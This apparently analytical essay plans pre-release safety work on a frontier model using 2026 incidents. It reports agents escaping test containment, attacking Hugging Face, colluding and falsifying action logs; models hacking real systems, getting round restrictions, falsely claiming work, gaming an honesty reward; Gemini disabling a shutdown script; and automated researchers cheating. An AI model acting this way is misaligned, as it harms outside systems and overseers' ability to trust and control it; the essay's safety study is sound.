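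The delay also did OpenAI fairly little harm, since it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. When a delay does less harm, a company should be willing to hold a model back at a lower chance of misalignment, so the same evidence might not have stopped a release that OpenAI needed more urgently.

Behavioural evidence had also changed OpenAI's plans earlier in the year. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work for a long time on one problem. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, staff used these failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring that followed its actions over a whole task.

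Watching the long-running model do real work led to changes in the model, the tests and the safeguards, which is more than Anthropic reported from the white-box audit of Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is not entirely fair because the long-running model had visible faults, while Sonnet 4.5 mostly behaved well. But it suggests that a company with six weeks before launch should not cut back on closely supervised internal use to make time for a white-box audit.

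Interpretability may still be useful after behavioural tests have found a fault. OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest and less willing to stay within its limits. Its staff could compare the model's internals with those of GPT-6 Astra, much as Anthropic compared two checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5. They could then check whether any difference they find causes the behaviour. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so finding the cause could help it avoid the same fault in the next release.

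## In what order the work should be done

Some safety work is useful, or safe, only after other work is finished. A company that tests a model before securing the test environment may cause the kind of harm it is testing for. If it trains the model against every check it has, it will have no independent check left when it decides whether to release the model. A company six weeks from launch has little time to recover from doing the work in the wrong order.

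### Containment before testing

In summer 2026, developers found out that testing a model can itself be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its released models have, because it wanted to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need at release. The agents escaped an environment that should have isolated them, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

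OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations, which were among its riskiest activities. It later found that giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which these evaluations also lacked, could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Evaluators sometimes have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and then they depend even more on isolation and monitoring.

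Poor containment can also make test results less reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Evaluators normally assume this record is accurate, so a model that can alter it can mislead them even if they read every line.

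Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. It has identified four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because an outside partner had set up the environments incorrectly. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and did not discover the incident until August, so it made its case for the release without knowing about the incident.

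Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but usually only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before the real test starts. Because this is risky too, they should do it under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

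Evaluators should also confirm before they start that the tasks have solutions. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed honestly had more reason to look for another way. Removing impossible tasks would not fix this tendency, but it would make the test less dangerous. If the company wants to know how its model handles impossible tasks, it can set them deliberately in a better-protected environment.

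The staff also need to know who can stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not realise its significance. They repaired the affected system and evaluations resumed. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules take little time to write, and without them staff may fail to act even when a good monitor detects a problem.

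Containment delays a lot of other work. In spring 2026, before it knew about the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Even this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused many of its research workloads until it could move them to stricter environments. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because the pause would otherwise have delayed the work needed to end it.

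Some work can start before containment is ready. A model that only reads fixed texts and has no tools can do little damage, and an interpretability team can use such texts to collect activations and train probes. In the six-week example, this team could start on the first day, while engineers check the test environments. Evaluators could run simple question-and-answer tests at the same time. Tests in which the model can run code or use a network should wait until the engineers have finished their checks.

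### Checks before internal use

Containment also matters when the company's own staff start using the model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers were wrong to organise their safety policies around public release. That approach works for cars and toys, where most of the danger is to customers. But before a powerful AI model is released, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while working on the company's systems.

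METR said developers should at minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast those capabilities before training and to protect the model's weights, which can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but thought it came too late to deal with these risks.

Anthropic introduced a check of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Previously, its staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran an automated audit twice, once normally and once with steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated.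 They also replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights.

The model refused to steal its weights, and the testers found no sign of a consistent hidden goal. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. They recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider use.

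The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the training several times in response. For example, the model sometimes tried to get round restrictions that stopped it from finishing a task. Anthropic detected this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses.

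A one-day test is unlikely to find behaviour this rare. If something happens once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. Some of the dishonest behaviour that Anthropic found occurred in fewer than 2 in a million responses, so testers would need at least about 1.5 million responses for the same chance. These figures assume that the test situations resemble real use and that someone notices the behaviour when it happens. Anthropic thinks its test did not resemble real use closely enough, because the automated auditor struggled to imitate very long tasks and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real internal work.

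Internal use revealed what the tests had missed, which could be an argument for starting it sooner. However, an early check can stop a model with obvious faults from getting access to the company's systems. A company can get much of the benefit of both by increasing access in stages. After the first check, a few dozen people could use the model with limited permissions while monitors read everything it does, and the company could add users and permissions as evidence accumulates.

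Anthropic also concluded that it should have practised its assessments on an earlier version. A broken script can use up much of a one-day test. The rest of the schedule was less tight. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the system card, internal use began on 24 February and Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. Most of the time for safety work therefore came after internal use had begun.

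### Cheap methods before costly ones

Once the model is in a safe environment, staff should usually first try the method that takes the least work and could answer their question. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems on a computer, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

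When the researchers read the model's chain of thought, what had looked like self-preservation seemed to be confusion over two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there because studying the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, and they no longer had a question that required it.

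Changing the prompt was important to this investigation because the chain of thought might have been misleading. If Gemini had been trying to protect itself, clearer instructions would probably not have stopped it every time. The result explains the behaviour in this experiment, but a model with a hidden goal might also comply once it realised how much its developers cared about the shutdown.

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows what can go wrong when staff stop after reading the chain of thought. In July 2026, the company said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The models had repeatedly written that they were in one. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

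Anthropic changed its mind mainly after trying other methods that required few resources. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the earlier conversation, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

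The same method made another model look worse than its transcript did. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

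Anthropic also examined the models' activations. For Mythos 5, this weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This agrees with the other evidence but would not have been convincing by itself. Anthropic learned more here from the experiments that took less work than from interpretability.

One reason to move on to a model's internals is a result that looks too good, like the zero rate of misaligned actions in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another is evidence that the model recognises tests, because it may recognise a new set of prompts too. Anthropic used white-box methods to estimate that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic thought this was low enough for the tests to remain informative. Using white-box methods,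 it also found a few training episodes in which the model was thinking about how its work would be graded but didn't mention this in its written reasoning.

Staff should also look inside the model when its explanation conflicts with its actions. The chain of thought can mislead a monitor that reads it, just as it can mislead a person. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. A probe might avoid this mistake, but staff would have to test that.

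The company could set a time limit in advance. If two days of reading transcripts and changing prompts have not explained a serious result, the interpretability team would take it over. Without a time limit, the behavioural team may keep trying new prompts until the launch. A minor fault that access limits would make harmless can wait.

### Preparation before the pre-release period

Staff investigating a problem should start with the methods that need the fewest resources, but more demanding tools may need preparation long before anyone uses them. Some interpretability tools must be trained on the internals of the particular model they will be used to study. Barez and colleagues report that training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours of processing time on H100s, which are powerful AI processors. A company with 64 of these could finish in about two and a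 half days.

The cost rises quickly with the size of the model. If a model has *L* layers and each activation contains *d* numbers, and the tool has *e* times as many features per layer as there are numbers in an activation, the number of parameters in the tool is:

*N* = ½ × *e* × *d*² × (*L*² + 3*L*)

Doubling both *L* and *d* makes the tool nearly 16 times as large. If the computation needed grew as much, training would take about 60,000 processor-hours, or more than five weeks on the same 64 processors. A company with a frontier model would need many more processors or a smaller tool, and it could not sensibly start this work after the six weeks had begun.

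The staff would then have to check the tool. In one test on a small model with 18 layers, researchers replaced part of the model's computation with the transcoders' version, and the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only about half the prompts. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring this on the model and task the team cares about before relying on the tool's explanations. They think training the tool can be worthwhile because a team can use it for many analyses, but that reason is less convincing for a company that has only one question and six weeks to answer it.

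Further training creates another problem, because it changes the model's weights and therefore its activations. If training changes how the model represents a concept, a probe for that concept may miss it or raise more false alarms, and the right strength for a steering vector may change too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may rebuild the new activations less accurately, and a feature that once had a clear meaning may respond to something else. A light final adjustment may do little damage, however.

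If the team retrained an SAE on the new version, it would have to interpret many features again. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from the same model, but with different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary much more, and the team might most need those rare ones to find an unusual fault. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in its audit of Sonnet 4.5 by using one SAE to compare an early version with the final one.

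The example texts for training a probe, the test scenarios and the software for running them should all still work on the next version of the model, so staff can probably train a new probe in hours. They can also keep a small set of labelled examples and run every probe on it whenever the model changes. If a probe does noticeably worse, they retrain it and set a new threshold.

A company should build its example texts and tests early, because they stay useful as the model changes. It should train its probes late, since replacing them takes little compute. An SAE is harder to schedule because it takes a lot of compute to train and can become outdated. If the company wants one, it should probably train it on a version from near the end of training and then measure how well it works on the final model. If it has not done this by the start of the six weeks, the interpretability team will usually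 do better with probes and steering vectors.

### Keeping a test held out

Before training starts, the company must also decide which checks to keep out of training, so that they remain independent tests of the model. Amodei made this point when he compared interpretability to a test set.

Anthropic saw something like this in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. Anthropic was using a reward to encourage honesty, and says that the model kept exploiting it by adding disclaimers and caveats to its answers. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and restarted from an earlier version. If staff had measured honesty only with the same reward, the model would have seemed to be improving.

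The chain of thought needs similar protection. Suppose an automated grader reads a model's reasoning and gives the model a lower score for writing that it plans to cheat. The model can raise its score by cheating less, or by cheating without writing about it. Either way, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would detect fewer signs of cheating, and staff could not tell which had happened. The simplest protection is to show the grader only the model's actions and answers.

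This separation can fail by accident. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' chains of thought because it worries that this would teach them to hide their real reasoning, but it found that software errors had caused some training runs to do so. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and added technical protections to prevent a repeat. A company six weeks from launch would not have time for this, but it could check its records for the same error in the first week, because the result affects how far it can trust its monitor.

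OpenAI has a related decision to make about what evidence its graders should use. After the Hugging Face attack, it increased its monitoring of the chain of thought and expanded its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. The monitoring and the graders will work better together if the graders judge the model's conduct from its actions, so that the chain of thought remains independent evidence.

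Monitors that run during training can create the same problem. If a monitor ends a task whenever it detects an escape attempt, only undetected attempts can earn a reward, so the model may learn to make attempts the monitor misses. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

These examples are about rewards, written reasoning and monitors, so they are only indirect evidence about probes. A model trained to satisfy a probe might lose the bad tendency, or might start to represent it in a way the probe can't detect. But a company that keeps every good detector out of training gives up a way of fixing the model. The project that removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training suggests that interpretability can help there. A company with several detectors can use some in training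 and save others that work differently for the release decision. If it has only one good detector, it should probably save that one for the release decision, unless it already knows about a serious fault that nothing else can fix.

Anthropic follows a version of this rule for its behavioural tests. Apart from the review of the model's behaviour during training, none of the alignment assessments of Mythos Preview used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as its training. After the 2026 incidents, the company also built a held-out test for the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5. More alignment training improved models' results on this test, which suggests the models learned something more general than how to pass their training tasks. But if Anthropic keeps using this test to choose training methods, the test will gradually stop being held out.

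A test based on a past incident has the same weakness once a company has used that incident to improve its monitor, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. Holding a test out is also not enough if the model can recognise it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show how they would behave in a real one.

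### A six-week schedule

Suppose six of the example company's forty safety staff specialise in interpretability, and that before the six weeks begin they have prepared example texts, practised the tests on an earlier version and chosen which checks to hold out. The schedule below is only an illustration, and a company that already had good containment could move faster.

| Week | Most of the staff | Interpretability team | If only four weeks remain |
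|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the test environments, start the monitors, then run a short test before internal use | Train probes and adjust steering vectors for this version | Keep |
| 2 | Run the main behavioural tests while a small group uses the model under monitoring | Repeat the most important tests with evaluation awareness suppressed | Keep |
| 3 | Investigate faults by reading transcripts and changing prompts, then start retraining | Study the serious results that these methods did not explain | Drop, except for faults that could stop the launch |
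| 4 | Finish retraining and repeat the short test before internal use continues | Check the probes on the new version and retrain them if necessary | Drop |
| 5 | Stop changing the model, repeat the main tests and try to defeat the safeguards | Run the held-out probes | Keep |
| 6 | Give outside testers the final version, fix the safeguards and decide whether to release | Give the most reliable probes to the monitoring team | Keep |

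In week 1, more than half of the staff might work on containment and monitoring, because the tests in week 2 depend on both. By week 3, most of those people could move to investigating faults. The interpretability team stays about the same size throughout, since few others could do its work at short notice.

If the company loses two weeks, it should give up the round of retraining and most of the open-ended work on the model's internals. Without retraining, the released model is the one that staff tested in weeks 1 and 2, so those results still apply and the probes need no adjustment. Staff can then focus the final tests on the safeguards and the held-out checks. But the company can no longer train away any faults it finds, so it has to limit what the model can do, offer it to fewer customers or postpone the launch.

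The company should not cut the final tests to keep the retraining, although managers may prefer this because retraining produces a visibly better model. Without those tests, it would be releasing a version that nobody had tested properly, and the retraining might have hidden a fault instead of removing it. If the delay comes in week 4, when retraining has already started, the company can return to the version it tested in week 2 and release it with tighter limits, provided those limits are enough to contain the faults it found. It should therefore keep that version, its probes and its test results until after the launch.

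## How the answer changes with the time available

People who disagree about interpretability are often assuming different deadlines. In 2025 Amodei thought reliable diagnosis of very advanced models was 5 to 10 years away, while Hobbhahn, who put interpretability in the second layer of his plan, was preparing for a deadline two or three years away. Both could be right about the tools and still recommend different work. A company six weeks from launch has to rely mostly on tools that already exist. But companies can sometimes delay a launch, and governments might be able to give the whole industry more time.

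### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, writes in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) that the time available for safety work depends on how much political support the work has. He describes four plans and a fifth case, Plan E, in which almost nobody is working on misalignment.

| Plan | Support and time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, about ten years | Extensive safety research while AI capabilities increase slowly |
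| B | US government backing, one to three years | Focused safety research |
| C | One company's lead of two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick handover to AI |
| D | A small team with limited compute and little support | Getting research out of AI, and preparing a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Building political support |

The handover is when people let AI systems take over safety research and rely on their judgement. Greenblatt expects a rough handover under Plan C because the company would have only months to prepare. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, and recommends concentrating on Plans C and D.

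Greenblatt doubted in 2024 that reverse-engineering models would provide much assurance. He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of making the risk ten times smaller than simpler methods could, and less than a 20 per cent chance of making it three times smaller. Even at those upper limits, and assuming no benefit otherwise, interpretability would remove on average about 16 per cent of the risk that simpler methods would leave. He thought some use of model internals could still help. But if AI able to replace human researchers arrived soon, he expected safeguards to be the main hope.

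Plan A's ten-year lead would cover the whole of Amodei's estimate, so a developer could reasonably fund ambitious interpretability and expect to use the results. On the same estimate, a lead of one to three years is too short for that work unless research speeds up. A company with a lead of a few months would have to adapt tools it already had, such as steering vectors or natural language autoencoders. A small team with little compute would probably do best with probes.

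The company in the six-week example is somewhere between Plans C and D. If it is two months ahead of its nearest competitor, postponing the launch by another six weeks would use up about 70 per cent of its lead. If it is nine months ahead, the same delay would use up about 15 per cent.

### What should be ready before AI does the research

Plans C and D both depend on AI doing much of the safety research, so some work has to be finished before that starts. Bowman made a checklist of this work for Anthropic in 2024. It included models aligned well enough to do useful research, safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it, strong protection against theft, tests prepared well before anyone needed them, and a plan for pausing development. He thought safeguards might be as important as alignment training at this stage, partly because their progress is easier to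 measure.

Bowman called interpretability one of Anthropic's main bets and hoped it would provide some of the strongest evidence in a safety case. But unless interpretability succeeded almost completely, he expected the main evidence of robustness to come from experts attacking the safeguards and from automated red-teaming. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 fits the second scenario better, since most of its argument would hold without interpretability.

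Josh Clymer, who also worked on the 2024 account of safety cases, proposed a narrower set of preparations in January 2025. He imagined a responsible developer that improves its models quickly until they greatly speed up its own research. Until then, it spends most of its safety resources on raising awareness of the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and making its computers extremely secure. Clymer would therefore postpone more safety research, including interpretability, until AI could help with it.

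In both plans, a model's first use as a researcher is an important deadline. If the company intends to use its new model for safety research, it has to know whether the model will do that work honestly, because poor research that goes unnoticed could undermine every later check that depends on it. In the weeks before launch, the company should therefore prioritise tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance, and probes that might detect either.

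### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some work goes faster with more people because they can do the parts at the same time. Forty people can read four times as many transcripts in a week as ten can. Other work is serial, so each step depends on the result of the one before. An interpretability team might have to train a sparse autoencoder, study its features, form a hypothesis about one of them, and run an experiment before it knows what to try next.

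If a project has *S* weeks of serial work and *P* person-weeks of work that people can divide between them, *n* people will need about:

*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*

If *S* is 4 weeks and *P* is 40 person-weeks, ten people would need eight weeks, twenty would need six, and forty would need five. No team, however large, could finish in less than four. The formula underestimates the time needed because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating and training new colleagues.

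A company with many staff and little time should prefer work it can divide among them, such as testing safeguards, reading transcripts, and building a separate probe for each fault. Research with many steps that must be done in order has to start earlier. If a company begins such research only once it is worried that the system has a hidden goal, more money may not help much.

### Whether AI could speed up interpretability

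Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has argued that the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon is not by itself a reason to put less effort into interpretability, though many people conclude that it is. If powerful AI does arrive soon, it will probably be because AI has automated much of AI research. The same systems could also do interpretability research, fitting decades of work into months or years.

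Suppose dangerous capabilities are *K* years of research away at today's speed, and AI makes capabilities research *c* times faster. They will then arrive in *K*/*c* years. If AI makes interpretability research *s* times faster, the amount of interpretability research done by then, measured in years at today's speed, is:

*sK*/*c*

When *s* equals *c*, interpretability gets *K* years' worth of research, however fast both are. If dangerous capabilities are ten years away at today's speed and AI makes everything ten times faster, they will arrive in one year, but interpretability will have had ten years' worth of research by then. If AI makes interpretability only five times faster while capabilities still advance ten times faster, interpretability will have had five years' worth, which is at the bottom of Amodei's range.

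Heimersheim thinks interpretability may be at least as easy to automate as other AI research because it depends less on hardware. He applies this argument to new fundamental approaches, not to larger versions of existing tools such as sparse autoencoders. He accepts that safeguards and evaluations become more important when time is short, and claims only that short timelines alone do not justify dismissing interpretability.

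One objection is that the AI systems would do ten years of research in that year, but the people supervising them would still have only one year, so they might have to rely on the AI to explain its discoveries. The systems might also be scheming and deliberately do poor work when people most needed their help. Another objection is that if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, interpretability research would benefit from both the extra years and the later acceleration. One person who replied to Heimersheim suggested giving research that depends on this acceleration about a third as much priority if powerful AI is less than three years away as if it is more than ten years away.

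Another reply was that AI systems may be able to finish a research programme quickly, but people have to understand the subject well enough to ask for the right programme. This is a reason to fund early interpretability research even if AI will later do most of the work. It gives a company six weeks from launch little reason to change its schedule.

### What automated researchers have done so far

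Researchers at Anthropic have begun to test how much safety work AI can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers, and argue that a shortage of human researchers is holding alignment back.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce ten faults in a model, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the result. Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a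 stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitor checked their code before each trial.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. If 1 is a perfect score, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on one benchmark is:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

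The best methods achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82 per cent for deception and 26 per cent for flattery. The best method for each fault also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly carried over to open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

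Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, so five agents cost about $960 for the full 48 hours. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

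A smaller experiment was closer to a real release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement across the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the early model had already received some alignment training.

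The agents in the study did alignment training, and success meant a better score on a behavioural test, so the study does not show that AI can automate interpretability research. The agents came closest to interpretability when they tried to prevent jailbreaks, where some of their methods edited a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it refuses a request. Human researchers had already discovered that direction.

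Interpretability would be harder to automate in the same way because researchers don't have an equally good score to improve. They could ask agents to build tools that find more of the planted faults in AuditBench. But Karvonen and colleagues found that success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, so the agents might build tools that work only on the benchmark. Capabilities research often has clearer measures of success, so in Heimersheim's terms, *s* could be well below *c*.

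Chen and colleagues raise a related concern, that alignment in general could improve more slowly than capabilities because some serious faults may be much slower to study. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short, but some faults may appear only when a model has worked for days. If each trial took three days, a team could run at most 14 in sequence in six weeks.

A later review confirmed that the agents also cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. The review relied partly on reading the agents' chains of thought, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. This kind of review might work less well on a model like GPT-6 Astra.

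If these results hold for frontier models, alignment training could take up much less of the pre-release period, and checking the trained model would become more important. Suppose a scan misses one misaligned model in ten, and an agent produces 50 versions without fixing the real fault. If the misses are independent, at least one version is almost certain to pass. A company that automates its retraining should therefore keep some checks, possibly including a good probe, away from the agents.

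### The pauses of 2026

The six-week limit is partly the company's own choice, and developers showed in 2026 that they can stop work when they are worried enough. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it added safeguards, and in late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

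Other companies had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model until January. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by then, WPXI reports. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

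A delay gives a safety team more time with one model, but it may hardly slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Lifland estimates that postponing initial training by six weeks would delay those capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. This could have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone it by about two months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty.

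A six-week delay would double the testing time for the company with six weeks until launch, but it would do little to solve the larger problem of interpretability tools arriving too late.

### The case for and against delay

In September, Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show both behaviours, so he thinks researchers could now use the time well. This applies to interpretability too, since a team can study evaluation awareness much more easily in a model that has it.

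The main argument against delay is that competitors may not wait, so a careful company could lose its lead to a less careful one. American developers are close to one another in capability, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei himself opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Delaying release also postpones the benefits. Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay would also postpone the feedback from use that Barez and colleagues consider valuable.

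These objections are stronger against some delays than others. A company can keep learning during a delay by letting its own staff use the model under monitoring, which is how Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview. Amodei's proposed waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to improve future ones but still allow other uses. Six weeks without a slightly better coding model is a small loss to most customers, although a long delay to medical research could lead to deaths.

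Competitors are a harder problem, but a pause need not be limited to one country. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei suggests and has ways to manage the risk of losing it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone took part. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as needed to keep the United States from falling behind.

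Governments have shown little interest in a slowdown so far. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected one and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". People are still making plans in case this changes, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* discusses a detailed one from the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a faster start, in which governments spend two to four weeks agreeing an interim deal that gives them about three months to negotiate a better one. Three months would help a developer adapt its existing interpretability tools, but is probably too short to develop fundamentally new ones.

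A single company can use the risk formula to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. In the earlier example, six weeks of work divided between safeguards, interpretability and alignment training reduced the risk of serious harm from 1.0 to 0.42 per cent. If another six weeks of the same work were half as effective, the risk would fall to about 0.28 per cent. That is a reduction of 0.14 percentage points, which would justify the delay if serious harm were more than about 700 times as bad as the delay. A catastrophe that killed many people could easily be that bad. A company that expected its customers to switch to a more dangerous rival would also have to count that risk.

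A delay is more useful if the company knows what it will do with the extra time. If the interpretability team has found a serious result it cannot explain, or if retraining has left no time for the final tests, a few more weeks could change the release decision. Waiting six weeks in the hope that interpretability methods will generally improve is much less likely to help.
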